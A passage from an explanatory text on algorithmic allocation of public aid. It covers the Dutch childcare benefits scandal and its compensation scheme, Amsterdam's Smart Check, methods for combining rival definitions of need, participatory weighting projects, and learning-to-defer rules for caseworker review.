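The model and the rule made each other's effects worse. The tax authority said it wanted to catch errors early, before families built up large debts. But under the strict reading an early check could itself create a large debt, and the model sent the checks mostly to people least able to repay one. The ministry found that families with incomes under €20,000, single parents, people without Dutch nationality and parents with several children in care were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest childcare scores. It attributed part of this to low-income families receiving the largest benefits, but could not rule out bias.

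An official study tried to separate the effects of the model from those of the officials. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) compared 600 childcare files that the model had selected with 600 that came from a simpler check on large benefits. Officials treated the two groups much alike:

| | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
|---|---|---|
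| Officials phoned the parent or a third party | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
| Officials sent a reminder after a missing or incomplete reply | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Officials marked the person for extra checks in future | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| Compensation office later recognised the person as a victim | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

The last row leaves out 100 files in each group that the researchers had picked because the person was a recognised victim. That row is the best evidence that what happened to a family after selection depended little on who or what had selected it. But the researchers took equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and raised benefits from each group, so the study cannot show whether the model's cases ended badly more often. They also did not judge whether the model had been right to pick anyone. Benefits service staff reviewed the files, though two outside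 professors supervised the design and results.

The model was also involved in only some of the cases. Officials checked the childcare benefit of 20,022 people the model had picked, and 4,451 of them were recognised victims by the time of the official count. That is about a tenth of the 43,753 victims the compensation office had recognised by the end of 2025, and the true share is probably somewhat higher because recognition continued after the count. Teams of officials found many other families by investigating childcare agencies, and they also selected by nationality. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they looked into all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

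A family's average loss depends on both its chance of being checked and the amount reclaimed for each error. Suppose officials find an error in 60 per cent of the files they check, and the model gives a single parent without Dutch nationality a 4 per cent chance of a check and a Dutch couple a 1 per cent chance. If officials reclaim €10,000 for each error, the single parent loses €240 on average and the couple €60. Giving everyone the same chance of a check would remove this gap, but if officials checked as many files as before, they would reclaim about as much money in total, from different people. Reclaiming €1,000 for each error would cut the average losses to €24 and €6, but the single parent would still be four times as likely to be checked.

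The legal reading and the officials who enforced it were therefore the main cause of the size of the debts, the lump-sum demands, the missing reminders and the refusal to explain what was wrong with a claim. According to Amnesty International, the tax authority also had a financial motive, because it had to show that its anti-fraud work recovered enough money to cover its costs. The debts pushed some families into eviction, unemployment and divorce. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, though nobody knows how many of those removals the debts caused. In December 2020 a first parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the government resigned the next month.

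The model itself harmed families through delayed payments, unequal exposure to checks and the spread of its scores. The tax authority passed the scores to teams investigating organised fraud and also used them to choose addresses for joint inspections with other agencies. The 2024 parliamentary inquiry concluded that the model had led to unequal treatment and stigma. These harms wronged even families whose benefits did not change, and reclaiming less money would not have prevented them.

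The tax authority could have used the same scores to help parents. If a high score means a form probably contains a mistake, an official can phone the parent and help correct it. The ministry says it moved towards this kind of help from 2016, but officials phoned somebody in only 96 of the 600 model-selected childcare files in the 2024 study.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The tax authority shut its model down for good in July 2020, but it still uses risk selection because it cannot check every application by hand. By the end of 2024 it was piloting a new model for rent benefit. Amsterdam had tried to build a fair model, Smart Check, for its own welfare payments. MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports described the project in 2025.

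Smart Check scored new welfare applications and marked some for investigation, a choice caseworkers had made until then. The city took precautions that the tax authority had not. It picked a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. The model used 15 features, such as earlier benefit claims and the applicant's assets, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city also checked which applicants the model wrongly marked. It consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, and the council opposed the project.

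The first test showed that the model still wrongly marked people with a migrant background more often than others. The model was trained on past investigations, so leaving out nationality did not remove the patterns in whom caseworkers had investigated and what they had found. The team gave some examples more weight and others less until the gap shrank. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it wrongly marked Dutch nationals and women more often instead. It would also have sent more people to investigation than caseworkers did, and it was hardly better at finding the applications that needed one. The city dropped the model later that year.

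One likely reason for the reversal is that the training files covered people whom somebody had already found suspicious, while the pilot covered ordinary applicants. A correction that balances errors in one group may not balance them in the other. The city discovered the reversal because it measured wrongful selections during the pilot, which the Dutch tax authority did not do in time. Caseworkers then went back to choosing whom to investigate. Their choices may also be biased, so they should be tested in the same way.

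### Who counts as a victim

In 2020 the Dutch government decided to compensate the families it had wronged, so it had to set another cut-off. It promised each victim at least €30,000 and expected several thousand people. By the end of 2025, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), 69,577 people had applied and the compensation office had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. About 14,740 of those recognised had failed a quick first test and succeeded only after a fuller review, in which staff looked at more records and heard the parent's story. With the first test alone, the office would have missed about a third of the victims it eventually recognised.

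The scheme returns the money a parent lost and adds 25 per cent of that amount, plus €500 for every half-year the problems lasted. A family that lost €10,000 and struggled for ten years would get the €10,000 back, along with €2,500 for the loss and €10,000 for the ten years. That comes to €22,500, so the scheme's minimum payment raises it to €30,000. Of the 43,674 victims whose review was complete, 26,532 received €30,000 or less. Because of the minimum, thousands of people don't have to argue over what they suffered, but a family with a modest debt gets the same sum as one with a debt several times larger.

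Officials also had to decide who counted as a victim. One ground was that the tax authority had stopped the benefit without sending a letter, which gave the parent no chance to respond. The ministry assumed that its records of these letters were incomplete, so it believed parents who said they had received none. This moved the burden of proof from the parents to the state. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing internal documents and seven people close to the work, reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents had not been victims (summarised in NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). Many of the letters were on file after all, and government auditors had confirmed earlier that year that the records were accurate. Officials had warned about this from the start, but the responsible politicians blocked the use of the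 records, partly because they feared that people would accuse the state of mistreating parents again.

The ministry did not deny the number but replied that nobody could establish it without reassessing every file. That is a fair point, because a letter on file does not prove that the tax authority treated a parent properly. In some work processes it stopped the benefit on the day it sent the reminder, although by law it had to wait until the deadline in the letter had passed. These parents had a warning but no real chance to respond, so the critics' figure is too high if it counts them as wrongly compensated.

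Believing parents was still a sensible first choice in 2020. The tax authority had lost documents that parents sent, and the scheme expected few claims. The presumption became hard to defend once officials knew the records were good, because they could then have identified everyone it protected from the files. At €30,000 each, 20,000 mistaken payments come to at least €600 million. The operation's budget is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The mistakes also delayed help for people who had been wronged, as Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports. The ministry will not ask for the money back. Two weeks later, a court found that one family had received nearly €700,000 although, "with the knowledge of now", it had not been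 a victim of the tax authority's bias, according to the news digest Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026).

Parents with further losses, such as a lost home or damaged health, can claim more, but the main problem with these claims is the queue. In January 2025 a committee led by former MP Chris van Dam warned that full compensation could take 15 to 20 years, according to NL Times' *Benefits scandal compensation could take 20 years if gov't doesn't intervene* (2025). About 9,000 parents were waiting for a commission that could handle about 900 a year, as Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) acknowledged. The government now steers parents to two faster routes, which offer standard sums and mostly assume that the wrongful reclaim caused the later trouble. Parents who prefer an individual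 calculation must show that this link is plausible, will probably receive less, and cannot change their minds afterwards.

The standard routes exclude parents who really owed the money but whom officials wrongly refused an instalment plan, and for now parents with small reclaims must meet further conditions to use them. Officials doubt that a small debt did serious damage. The size of a debt is a poor guide to how badly the state behaved, because under the strict rule a small reclaim could mean that the tax authority had taken back a small benefit in full. It is a better guide to the damage, though a few hundred euros can matter a great deal to somebody on a very low income.

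The government aims to finish the payments by the end of 2027. In September 2026 the foundation that runs the main route was handling about 300 claims a month but needed to handle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). By mid-October the government was expected to miss the deadline, and the responsible minister, Sandra Palmen, told parliament that each year of delay would cost about €200 million, as Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported. One MP suggested taking the simpler cases first, which would shorten the queue quickly but leave the families with the most complicated damage waiting longest.

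## Calculating with several definitions of need at once

The Dutch compensation office could draw up two queues, one with the simplest claims first and one with the worst damage first, before choosing between them. Software makes this easy because it can rank the same people under every definition of need that officials seriously defend and show where the lists differ.

Suppose a town's supported housing scheme has two places and five qualifying households. Staff have scored each household on three of the candidate measures of need. Severity runs from 0 to 10, risk is the chance of losing the home within a year without help, and gain is measured in points on a 100-point scale of how well the household manages.

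| Household | Severity | Risk | Gain | Definitions that give it a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 80% | 10 | Severity, risk |
| B | 8 | 60% | 40 | Severity, gain |
| C | 5 | 70% | 45 | Risk, gain |
| D | 6 | 50% | 15 | None |
| E | 3 | 30% | 20 | None |

### Separate results side by side

The simplest method is to print the three lists and stop there. For each household *i*, the software counts the definitions that put it among the top *k*, where *k* is the number of places:

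n(i) = number of definitions under which i ranks in the top k

Here n is 2 for A, B and C, and 0 for D and E, so the officials can see that they disagree about three households. They can also see why, since A is the worst off but would gain the least.

The count doesn't determine who gets the two places, and it depends on the budget in ways that may surprise a council. With a third place, B would get in under every definition, but two new households would enter the dispute, because D would get in under severity and E under gain.

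### Weighted sums

Most scoring systems go further and add the measures together:

S(i) = w₁ × severity(i) + w₂ × risk(i) + w₃ × gain(i)

Each w is the weight that the office gives to a definition. Even with equal weights, which sound neutral, the result depends on how the office puts the three measures on a common scale. In the table, all three measures have the same weight and only the scale changes.

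| How the office scales the scores | A | B | C | D | E | Who gets the places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the raw numbers | 99 | 108 | 120 | 71 | 53 | C and B |
| Divides each score by the top of its scale (10, 100, 100) | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.65 | 1.25 | 0.80 | A and B |
| Gives the lowest household 0 and the highest 1 on each measure | 2.00 | 2.29 | 2.13 | 1.04 | 0.29 | B and C |

Adding raw numbers is a mistake, because severity can never contribute more than 10 points. Both of the other scales are common, but they give different results for A and C.

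Small changes in the weights can also change who gets a place. On the third scale, equal weights give the places to B and C. If the council lowers the weight on gain from 33 to 30 per cent and splits the rest between severity and risk, A replaces C. Few councillors could justify choosing one of these weights over the other.

Another weakness of the third scale is that one applicant's withdrawal can change which of the others get places. Suppose E withdraws. E was never close to a place, but it had the lowest severity and the lowest risk, so it set the bottom of both scales. When the software recalculates without E, A scores 2.00, B 1.94 and C 1.67, and C loses its place to A. C's caseworker would have a hard time explaining this to C. Fixed scales avoid this problem, but they make a measure count for less than its weight suggests when the applicants are close together on it.

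No choice of weights, however, gives a place to D or E. B and C both beat E on every measure. B also beats D on every measure, so D could get a place only by overtaking both A and C. On the fixed scales, D overtakes A only if gain carries more than 85 per cent of the weight, and C only if severity carries more than two-thirds, so it cannot overtake both. An office can therefore turn down D and E without settling its weights, which is useful when the weights are the hardest thing to agree on.

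### Voting among definitions

An office can avoid the question of scale by using only each definition's ranking of the households and treating the definitions as voters. Adding each household's positions gives A, B and C a total of 7 each, D 11 and E 13. The Borda rule, a voting method discussed again later in this section, does the same sum in reverse, giving *m* − *k* points to the household in position *k* on a list of *m*. A, B and C get 8 points each, so three households tie for two places.

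Another method compares the households two at a time. A ranks above both B and C on severity and risk, so it beats each of them by two definitions to one. C beats B on risk and gain. The order is A, C, B, and the places go to A and C.

A reasonable official could defend any of the three methods, but each selects a different pair of the three contested households. Fixed scales select A and B, stretched scales select B and C, and pairwise majority selects A and C. Choosing how to combine the definitions is a value judgment too, so it needs its own row in the town's list, with the elected council as the authority.

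The council can choose between the methods more sensibly by looking at how they treat A, which comes first on two definitions and last on the third, gain. Under pairwise majority, A would win even if help did it no good at all. The stretched scale takes full account of how little A would gain. The council has a reason to prefer the majority method if it would house A even when help did no good, but it will prefer a method that favours B if it would rather pick households with a fair claim under every definition.

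Voting also gives power to whoever draws up the list of definitions. Severity and risk both measure how bad a household's situation is or will become, so that view of need gets two votes while gain gets one. Suppose the council adds a fourth definition, expected years of independent living, which ranks the households in the same order as gain. The Borda points become 12 for C, 11 for B and 8 for A, and A is no longer selected.

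### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem that seems to rule out any satisfactory way of combining several definitions of need. It concerns rules that turn several voters' rankings of three or more options into one ranking. If every voter ranks one option above another, the combined ranking should too, and the combined order of any two options should depend only on how the voters rank those two. These seem like minimal conditions, but *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which treats moral theories as voters, explains that any non-random rule that meets both is a dictatorship, in which one voter always gets its way.

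Under the Borda rule, taking D and E off the list turns the three-way tie into 4 points for A, 3 for C and 2 for B, although nobody has changed their view of A, B or C. Pairwise majority avoids this problem, but it can fail to produce an order. If B's severity were 10 instead of 8, A would beat C, C would beat B, and B would beat A.

Arrow's theorem is not a reason for the town to give up combining definitions. An office that ranks everyone by a single definition has chosen a dictatorship in the theorem's sense, usually without a debate. The theorem also covers only rules that work from rankings. A weighted sum uses the size of the differences as well, so it can meet both conditions if the town can defend a fixed scale for each measure.

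The town could also draw one definition at random each month and follow it. In the example, A, B and C would each have a two-in-three chance of a place, since each gets one under two of the three definitions. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* warns that random voting has significant problems. One is that two households with the same scores could get different answers in March and April because of the draw. Still, a council that cannot agree may find an open lottery between definitions easier to defend than a 33 per cent weight.

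### Moral uncertainty

So far the definitions have stood for people who disagree. An official may instead be unsure which definition is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and their most influential proposal, maximising expected choiceworthiness, treats it like uncertainty about facts:

EC(i) = sum over all definitions T of C(T) × CWₜ(i)

C(T) is the official's credence in a definition T, meaning how likely they think it is to be right. CWₜ(i) is how strongly that definition supports helping household *i*. If the credences are 50 per cent for severity, 30 for risk and 20 for gain, and scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, household A gets 0.80, B 0.77 and C 0.61, so the places go to A and B.

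The calculation is a weighted sum in which each weight is a credence, meaning how likely a definition of need is to be the right one. A weight of 20 per cent on gain means that gain is probably the wrong definition but might be the right one, whereas in an ordinary weighted sum it would mean that gain matters somewhat. A good argument should change a credence, but the council should decide how important each goal is in a public programme.

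The formula also works only if all the definitions measure choiceworthiness in the same unit. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) divides moral theories into those whose numbers can be compared across theories, those whose numbers cannot, and those that only rank options. Severity, risk and gain belong in the second group, because no fact determines how many points of gain are worth one point of severity.

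A definition with very large numbers can therefore decide the result even when the official gives it little credence. Suppose an official gives a 1 per cent credence to the view that the longest wait creates an absolute claim. On that view, housing E, which has waited longest, is worth 1,000 and housing anyone else is worth nothing. E's expected choiceworthiness is then more than 10, while no other household can reach 1. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) criticises the method for this and proposes alternatives that combine the theories as if adding up the welfare of a society's members. Rescaling every definition to run from 0 to 1 also prevents this, but it causes the problem that arose when E withdrew.

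*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* suggests that when nobody knows how to compare theories, each should have influence in proportion to our credence in it, however large or small the values it assigns. This again favors voting, and the best-known form is the moral parliament, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2009. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to our credence in it, and the delegates debate, bargain and vote.

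With equal delegations for severity, risk and gain, a straight vote would house A and C, since that pair beats each of the other two pairs by two delegations to one. Bargaining could change this. If A's place went to B, the severity delegates would lose only one point, while the gain delegates would win 30. In return, the gain delegates could offer their votes next month for a household in a desperate state, and the severity delegates would do well to accept. B and C would then get the places. The parliament takes account of how much each side has at stake, which is its main attraction, but someone has to write the rules of bargaining before it can run as software.

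Giving each definition a spending limit is simpler to program. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a method for funding local projects in which a committee of citizens first agrees on the values that matter. The voters and the values then each get a virtual budget, with a receipt showing how it was spent. In the housing example, each definition would have two-thirds of a place to spend every month. If severity and risk each used half a place to house A, they would each have a sixth left. Gain would still have its full two-thirds, so it would count most in choosing who gets the next place. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) proposes a ranking rule, based on a weighted sum, that also aims to give each view a fair share across a series of decisions.

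A deeper objection is that a public body should not start from credences. Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, argues that researchers often describe moral disagreement as doubt about which single theory is correct, when several conflicting positions may all be acceptable in the same case. Yaacov's account fits the officials who argued over Ruth and Omar better, because each was sure. A town has no credence of its own, so a programmer who enters "50, 30, 20" is recording somebody's opinion. Expected choiceworthiness is more useful to one official thinking through a hard case than to a council settling a policy.

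### Asking a panel of people

If the weights reflect somebody's opinion, the office can choose whose opinion to use. In the late 2010s several research groups asked people to choose between pairs of cases, fitted a model to the answers, and used the model to decide new cases. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) did this with data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Some of the same researchers then helped apply the idea to food aid.

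*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit. Shops call to donate spare food, a dispatcher picks a food pantry or shelter, and a volunteer delivers the food. Dispatchers often chose whichever was convenient, and 20 per cent of the recipient organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. Sending food to poorer areas would be fairer but could mean longer drives.

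The researchers recruited 23 people among the staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. Over a year, each participant built a model of their own views:

1. The participant chose between pairs of possible recipients that differed in such things as distance, poverty rate and time since the last donation. Software fitted a weight to each factor, so that the value of sending food to recipient x was the weighted sum of x's features.
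2. Participants who wanted to could also write their own scoring rule by giving points to each factor.
3. They compared the two models on example decisions and kept the one that represented them better.

For every new donation, each person's model ranked all possible recipients, and the Borda rule combined the rankings. The dispatcher saw the top recommendations with their Borda scores and the average rank that each group of participants had given them. On past donations, the algorithm spread food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Building the models also revealed inconsistencies in how the organisation's managers had been making decisions.

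The people who eat the food had no models of their own. The researchers explained that clients seldom know where donations come from, that the non-profit had no contact details for them, and that staff of the recipient organisations could speak for them. These reasons are practical, but leaving clients out makes the panel weak on Fraser's test of who takes part in defining needs. All but one of the participants were white, and the average household income among those who reported it was $65,700. The researchers said they would try to recruit more widely.

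The result depends on who is on the panel, because a panel counts people's votes, while the earlier methods counted definitions. Suppose ten people vote on the five households, and six rank by gain, two by severity and two by risk. C gets 32 points, B 28 and A 16, so the tie among the three disappears. A panel of rehabilitation staff and a panel of night-shelter staff could both follow the rules and house different families. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) names this voting scheme as a possible way to govern AI systems assembled from many people's components, but its researchers ran their own systems centrally.

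### Kidney exchange

Kidney patients often have a relative who is willing to donate but is not a match. A kidney exchange arranges swaps so that each donor gives to somebody else's relative. The software looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, and there are often several such sets. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) uses public opinion to choose among them.

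They first asked 100 online participants which facts about patients a policy should and should not take into account. Age, behaviour that affects health, and general health came out on top. Another 289 people then judged all 28 pairs that can be made from eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The researchers turned the choices into a score for each patient with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer patient i to patient j is

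P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The young, healthy, light drinker got a score of 1, and an otherwise identical patient with cancer in remission got 0.236. The model therefore predicts that 81 per cent of people (1 / 1.236) would choose to save the first. The researchers point out that this does not mean saving the first is four times as important.

In simulations of five years of exchanges, the scores did not change the share of patients who got a kidney, about 62 per cent, but strongly affected which patients did. Patients with the highest score received a kidney nearly twice as often as those with the lowest. Most of the effect was on patients whose blood types made them hard to match. The researchers then replaced the scores with almost equal numbers in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), and the results hardly changed.

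That last finding doesn't carry over to the town's weights. The kidney scores only broke ties between equally good sets of swaps, so almost all of their effect came from their order. The weights on severity, risk and gain determine the order itself, and a change of three percentage points was enough to swap A for C.

The tie-breaking design is still worth copying. A council that agrees on one definition of need but disputes the rest can rank households by the agreed one and use the other definitions only to break ties. Freedman and colleagues did not recommend their weights for real patients. They wanted doctors, patients, donors and others to help set the weights. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) examines how people's preferences differ, which a single score per patient hides.

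### AllotNet

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), published in November, is the most ambitious recent attempt to keep those differences. It presents a small model meant to help humanitarian agencies decide whom to help first. The model's training data are to come from Allot, an online study in six languages. Participants work through 27 dilemmas in which the budget can't cover everyone. Allot describes each option by its effect on seven ethical criteria, which Nowak is keeping secret until August 2030 so that participants don't learn how the study scores them.

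AllotNet has eight sets of weights where an ordinary scoring model has one. Each set represents a moral outlook, and the value of option *a* to a participant is

u(a) = g₁(x · B₁) + g₂(x · B₂) + … + g₈(x · B₈) + a small correction

Here x describes the option, each B is the set of weights for one outlook, and each g is the model's estimate of the participant's share of that outlook, based on factors such as language, country and speed of answering. The higher an option's u is relative to the other options, the more likely the participant is to pick it. The eight sets of weights form a table of 120 numbers that an auditor can read.

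Nowak has tested the model only on an invented population. A program generated about 104 million answers using eight hidden moral types, which AllotNet had to infer. It recovered the exact order of importance of the seven criteria. It sorted the invented participants into their types fairly well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. All 16 checks that Nowak had fixed in advance passed, though Nowak says two of them prove less than their titles suggest.

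The simulated answers were generated using the model's own assumptions, so the simulation shows that the method can find eight outlooks if they exist and if people add up criteria as the model assumes. It is not evidence of how real people judge need. The only real answers so far are 206 from 12 people trying out the website, and Nowak excluded them. The real study will yield far fewer answers than the simulation, perhaps too few for this kind of model, so Nowak has registered a simpler statistical model for comparison.

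The simulation also showed a problem that would affect a real system. After AllotNet scores households by moral priority, a second program spends the budget where it brings the most improvement per dollar. Among 400,000 invented households, only 384 of the 1,000 with the highest moral scores received aid. The other 616 had nearly the same scores and slightly worse need. They were mostly larger families, whose basic living costs were about 50 per cent higher, and the program gave no extra weight to closing the same relative gap for eight people rather than two. The household ranked 281st lacked 97 per cent of what it needed and got nothing, while the one ranked 221,544th lacked 6 per cent and got a package costing $40.

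A line of code that divides by cost can undo a council's agreement on how to weigh severity, risk and gain. Comparing the final list of people helped with the ranking the council approved shows whether this has happened. Nowak made this comparison and also ran the spending program on four real household surveys, where it left out between 23 and 78 per cent of the households with the worst food insecurity.

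### Minorities in the average

Nowak built eight sets of weights because of a known fault in models that learn one score from many people's choices. When people judge by different standards and the model has no data on which standard each person uses, the score it learns amounts to a Borda count across the standards. That score can rank an option first even if it harms a minority.

Suppose that on a panel of 100 people, 60 rank the five households by gain and 40 rank them by severity. The Borda totals are 300 for B, 280 for C, 160 for A, 140 for D and 120 for E. Nobody on the panel ranked the households in that order. The places go to B and C, the two households the 60 ranked highest, and A, the first choice of the other 40, gets nothing. If similar households apply every month, households like A get nothing every month, and an official who sees only the combined list cannot tell that anybody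 disagreed.

For a single month, B is a good compromise, because it is everyone's second choice and somebody has to lose when there are two places. Over a year, though, a budget for each definition, as in *Komitee Equal Shares*, would give the 40 some of the places. The office should also keep each group's ranking next to the combined one. Dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue, for example, saw the average rank from each group.

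AllotNet only partly solves the problem. It learns eight outlooks separately, but the program that spends the budget uses one set of weights. Nowak leaves it to a person to set those weights, and so to decide how much the less common outlooks count.

Yaacov also objects that adding up scores flattens moral disagreement and cannot replace reasoning about the case. Weights learned in advance become wrong when discussion changes what people think the case is about. C's 70 per cent risk might come from one landlord's mistaken notice, which a phone call would fix, and no method of combining scores would reveal that. This is a good reason to send A, B and C to a person who can look further (see the next section), but a weaker reason not to calculate, since the calculation singled them out.

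### Definitions that the law excludes

Showing several definitions of need side by side can also give weight to one that should have none, even if the display looks balanced. If a statute tells the town to house the worst off first, a system that gives a third of the weight to how much each person would gain is changing the law, much as Robodebt did when it replaced fortnightly income with an average.

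The remedy is to filter the definitions before combining them. Yaacov proposes a threshold that excludes impermissible positions and lets local priorities vary above it. For a welfare office, the first threshold is the law. Under the statute in the example, the places go to A and B, and the other two measures may at most be used to break ties. If a court instead ruled out gain as a measure because it works against people with lasting disabilities, severity and risk would remain. A would get a place under both, and the only dispute would be whether B or C gets the other.

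Public opinion is a poor substitute for this filter. Freedman and colleagues kept only facts about patients that more people wanted to count than to ignore, which excluded race. But criminal record passed that test, by nine mentions to four, and the researchers left it out only because they used the three most popular categories. Heavy drinking was in one of those categories, and participants held it against patients more than they did a history of cancer.

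Software can also filter out biases after a model has learned them. AllotNet estimates how far participants favour people like themselves and some kinds of recipient over others, so that the software can switch those preferences off for real decisions. Nowak argues that a model has to detect a bias before anyone can show that they removed it. Using an ordinary household questionnaire as the input is safer still, because it gives the model no information on which those preferences could act.

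### Delay

Consulting people on weights takes time, and households have to wait while it happens. WeBuildAI took a year with 23 participants, eight of whom left early because their schedules or jobs changed. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites WeBuildAI as evidence that participation can bring an algorithm's outcomes into line with local values, but warns that repeated consultation without visible results may tire people. Arkansas kept new applicants waiting for care while it had no approved method.

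The calculation takes seconds, but agreeing on the method takes longer. A town can therefore publish an interim rule and use it to fill places while it consults. It can also shorten the consultation by rerunning past cases, as for the other value judgments on its list. If 200 households got places last year and every lawful definition would have chosen the same 170, the council needs to ask people only about the kinds of household that compete for the other 30. Surveys can be quick too. The participants who judged 28 pairs of kidney patients took seven minutes on average, though people recruited online may not resemble those who depend on a local service.

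Estimating gain well may take the longest. Until the town has a good estimate, it can rank by severity and risk alone, as long as it states in the published rule that gain is missing and that including it might have put C ahead of A.

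## Sending cases to a person who can change the result

Rival definitions of need gave different results for only three of the five households competing for supported housing, so a caseworker could look closely at just those three. This helps only if the caseworker can find out something missing from the software's data, or has the authority to settle a question the software can't. In many offices, staff can do neither. Since 1 November 2025, the assessors who interview older Australians about home care have had no power to change the result that an algorithm calculates from the answers.

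### Learning to defer

Computer scientists have a standard method for choosing which cases to pass to a person, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) called learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly*. A simpler system passes on the cases it is least certain about. Madras and colleagues wanted the software to consider the person receiving the case as well, because handing over a hard case gains nothing if that person does no better with it.

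For an applicant with record x, the software defers if

E[loss(h, Y) | x] + c < E[loss(m, Y) | x]

Here m is the software's decision, h is the caseworker's, and Y is the correct one. The loss is the harm done when a decision differs from Y, E is the expected average for people with that record, and c is the cost of the caseworker's time.

Suppose the town assigns a loss of 2 to a wrong refusal and 1 to a wrong award. Its software would refuse Omar, and there is a 15 per cent chance that he should get help, so the expected loss is 0.30. A caseworker who visited him would have a 4 per cent chance of wrongly refusing aid and a 2 per cent chance of wrongly awarding it, for an expected loss of 0.10. If the visit itself adds 0.08, the total expected loss from deferring is 0.18, so the software passes the case to the caseworker. If the visit adds 0.25, the total is 0.35, so the software refuses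 him without a visit.

To learn when to defer, the software needs past cases with three things recorded: its own decision, the caseworker's decision and the correct decision. Training then looks for the rule that makes this total as small as possible:

sum over cases i of (1 − sᵢ) × loss(mᵢ, Yᵢ) + sᵢ × (loss(hᵢ, Yᵢ) + c)

The switch s is 1 when the software defers to a caseworker and 0 when it decides the case itself. Over thousands of cases, the software can learn, for example, that caseworkers make better decisions than it does about people who live alone, but not about people whose forms are complete and recent.

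This works well for questions of fact that somebody can later check, such as whether a scanned payslip shows $500 or $900, or whether Omar can wash without help.

### Cases without a correct answer

When Ruth and Omar compete for the last place, nobody can establish the value of Y, because the officials disagree about it and no later event will prove one of them right. Designers who still want to use the method must replace Y with something else, and each obvious substitute causes problems.

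One option is to train the software on officials' past decisions. The caseworker's decision then counts as correct by definition, so the software learns that caseworkers never make mistakes and that it is wrong whenever it departs from their habits. If the office used to favour applicants with persistent relatives, the software will learn to do so too.

A system can also measure need by a later event, such as whether the person moved into a care home within a year. This settles the disagreement by applying one definition of need, the risk of a particular harm, to everyone.

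The third is a panel's majority vote, and it does the most damage. Suppose 60 of 100 officials would choose Omar and 40 would choose Ruth. The training data then record Omar as the correct answer, so any caseworker who agrees with the 40 appears to be bad at her job, and the software learns to keep such cases away from her. After training on the same label many times, the software may also become very confident about these cases, so people won't see a low confidence score that alerts them to the disagreement.

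### Deferring when accepted definitions disagree

An office can use a different rule that doesn't need a correct answer. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the decisions that each accepted definition of need would give, the software defers whenever

d₁(x), d₂(x), …, dₙ(x) are not all the same

To count as accepted, a definition of need must be permitted by law and approved by someone with authority. Adding a definition can never shorten the list of deferred cases, and one that hardly anybody defends could add more cases than staff can handle.

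The staff time needed for second looks is the number of applicants multiplied by the share on whom the definitions disagree and the hours each case takes. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an aged care assessment in October 2025. If definitions disagreed about 15 per cent of them and a second look took three hours, the extra work would be about 51,000 hours, or 32 assessors working full-time for a year. At 60 per cent, it would take 127 assessors. People on the list outside hospitals were already waiting 53.5 days on average, and assessors doing second looks would have less time for first assessments.

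An office can save staff time by sending a case to a person only when the definitions of need give very different results. If two definitions put someone on adjacent funding levels, the software can apply the published default, and staff can review the cases where the definitions are three or four levels apart. A pilot on last year's cases would show how many of those there are.

If the caseworker picks the definition of need she prefers, Ruth's chances depend on which caseworker gets her file, and an unelected official makes a value judgment that the council should make. The caseworker is more useful when she looks for facts that could remove the disagreement, such as a specialist's opinion on Omar's recovery. If the facts don't settle it, the council's published default should apply, and the caseworker should record that the case was close.

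The rule also misses errors that affect every definition. If Omar left the question about washing blank, all the definitions may agree on the wrong result. The software would then have no reason to defer, so the office needs a way for a person to override the result. Australia removed this kind of override from a national system just as it made that system's results more consequential.

### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

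Support at Home, which began on 1 November 2025, is the Australian government's programme of nursing, personal care and household help for older people living at home. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers in a digital application called the Integrated Assessment Tool. A rule-based algorithm turns the answers into one of eight funding levels, and a separate algorithm uses them to set the person's priority category, which determines how soon they get help. At the start, yearly budgets ranged from about $10,700 on the lowest level to about $78,100 on the highest, and the fifth level was worth about $10,000 more than the fourth.

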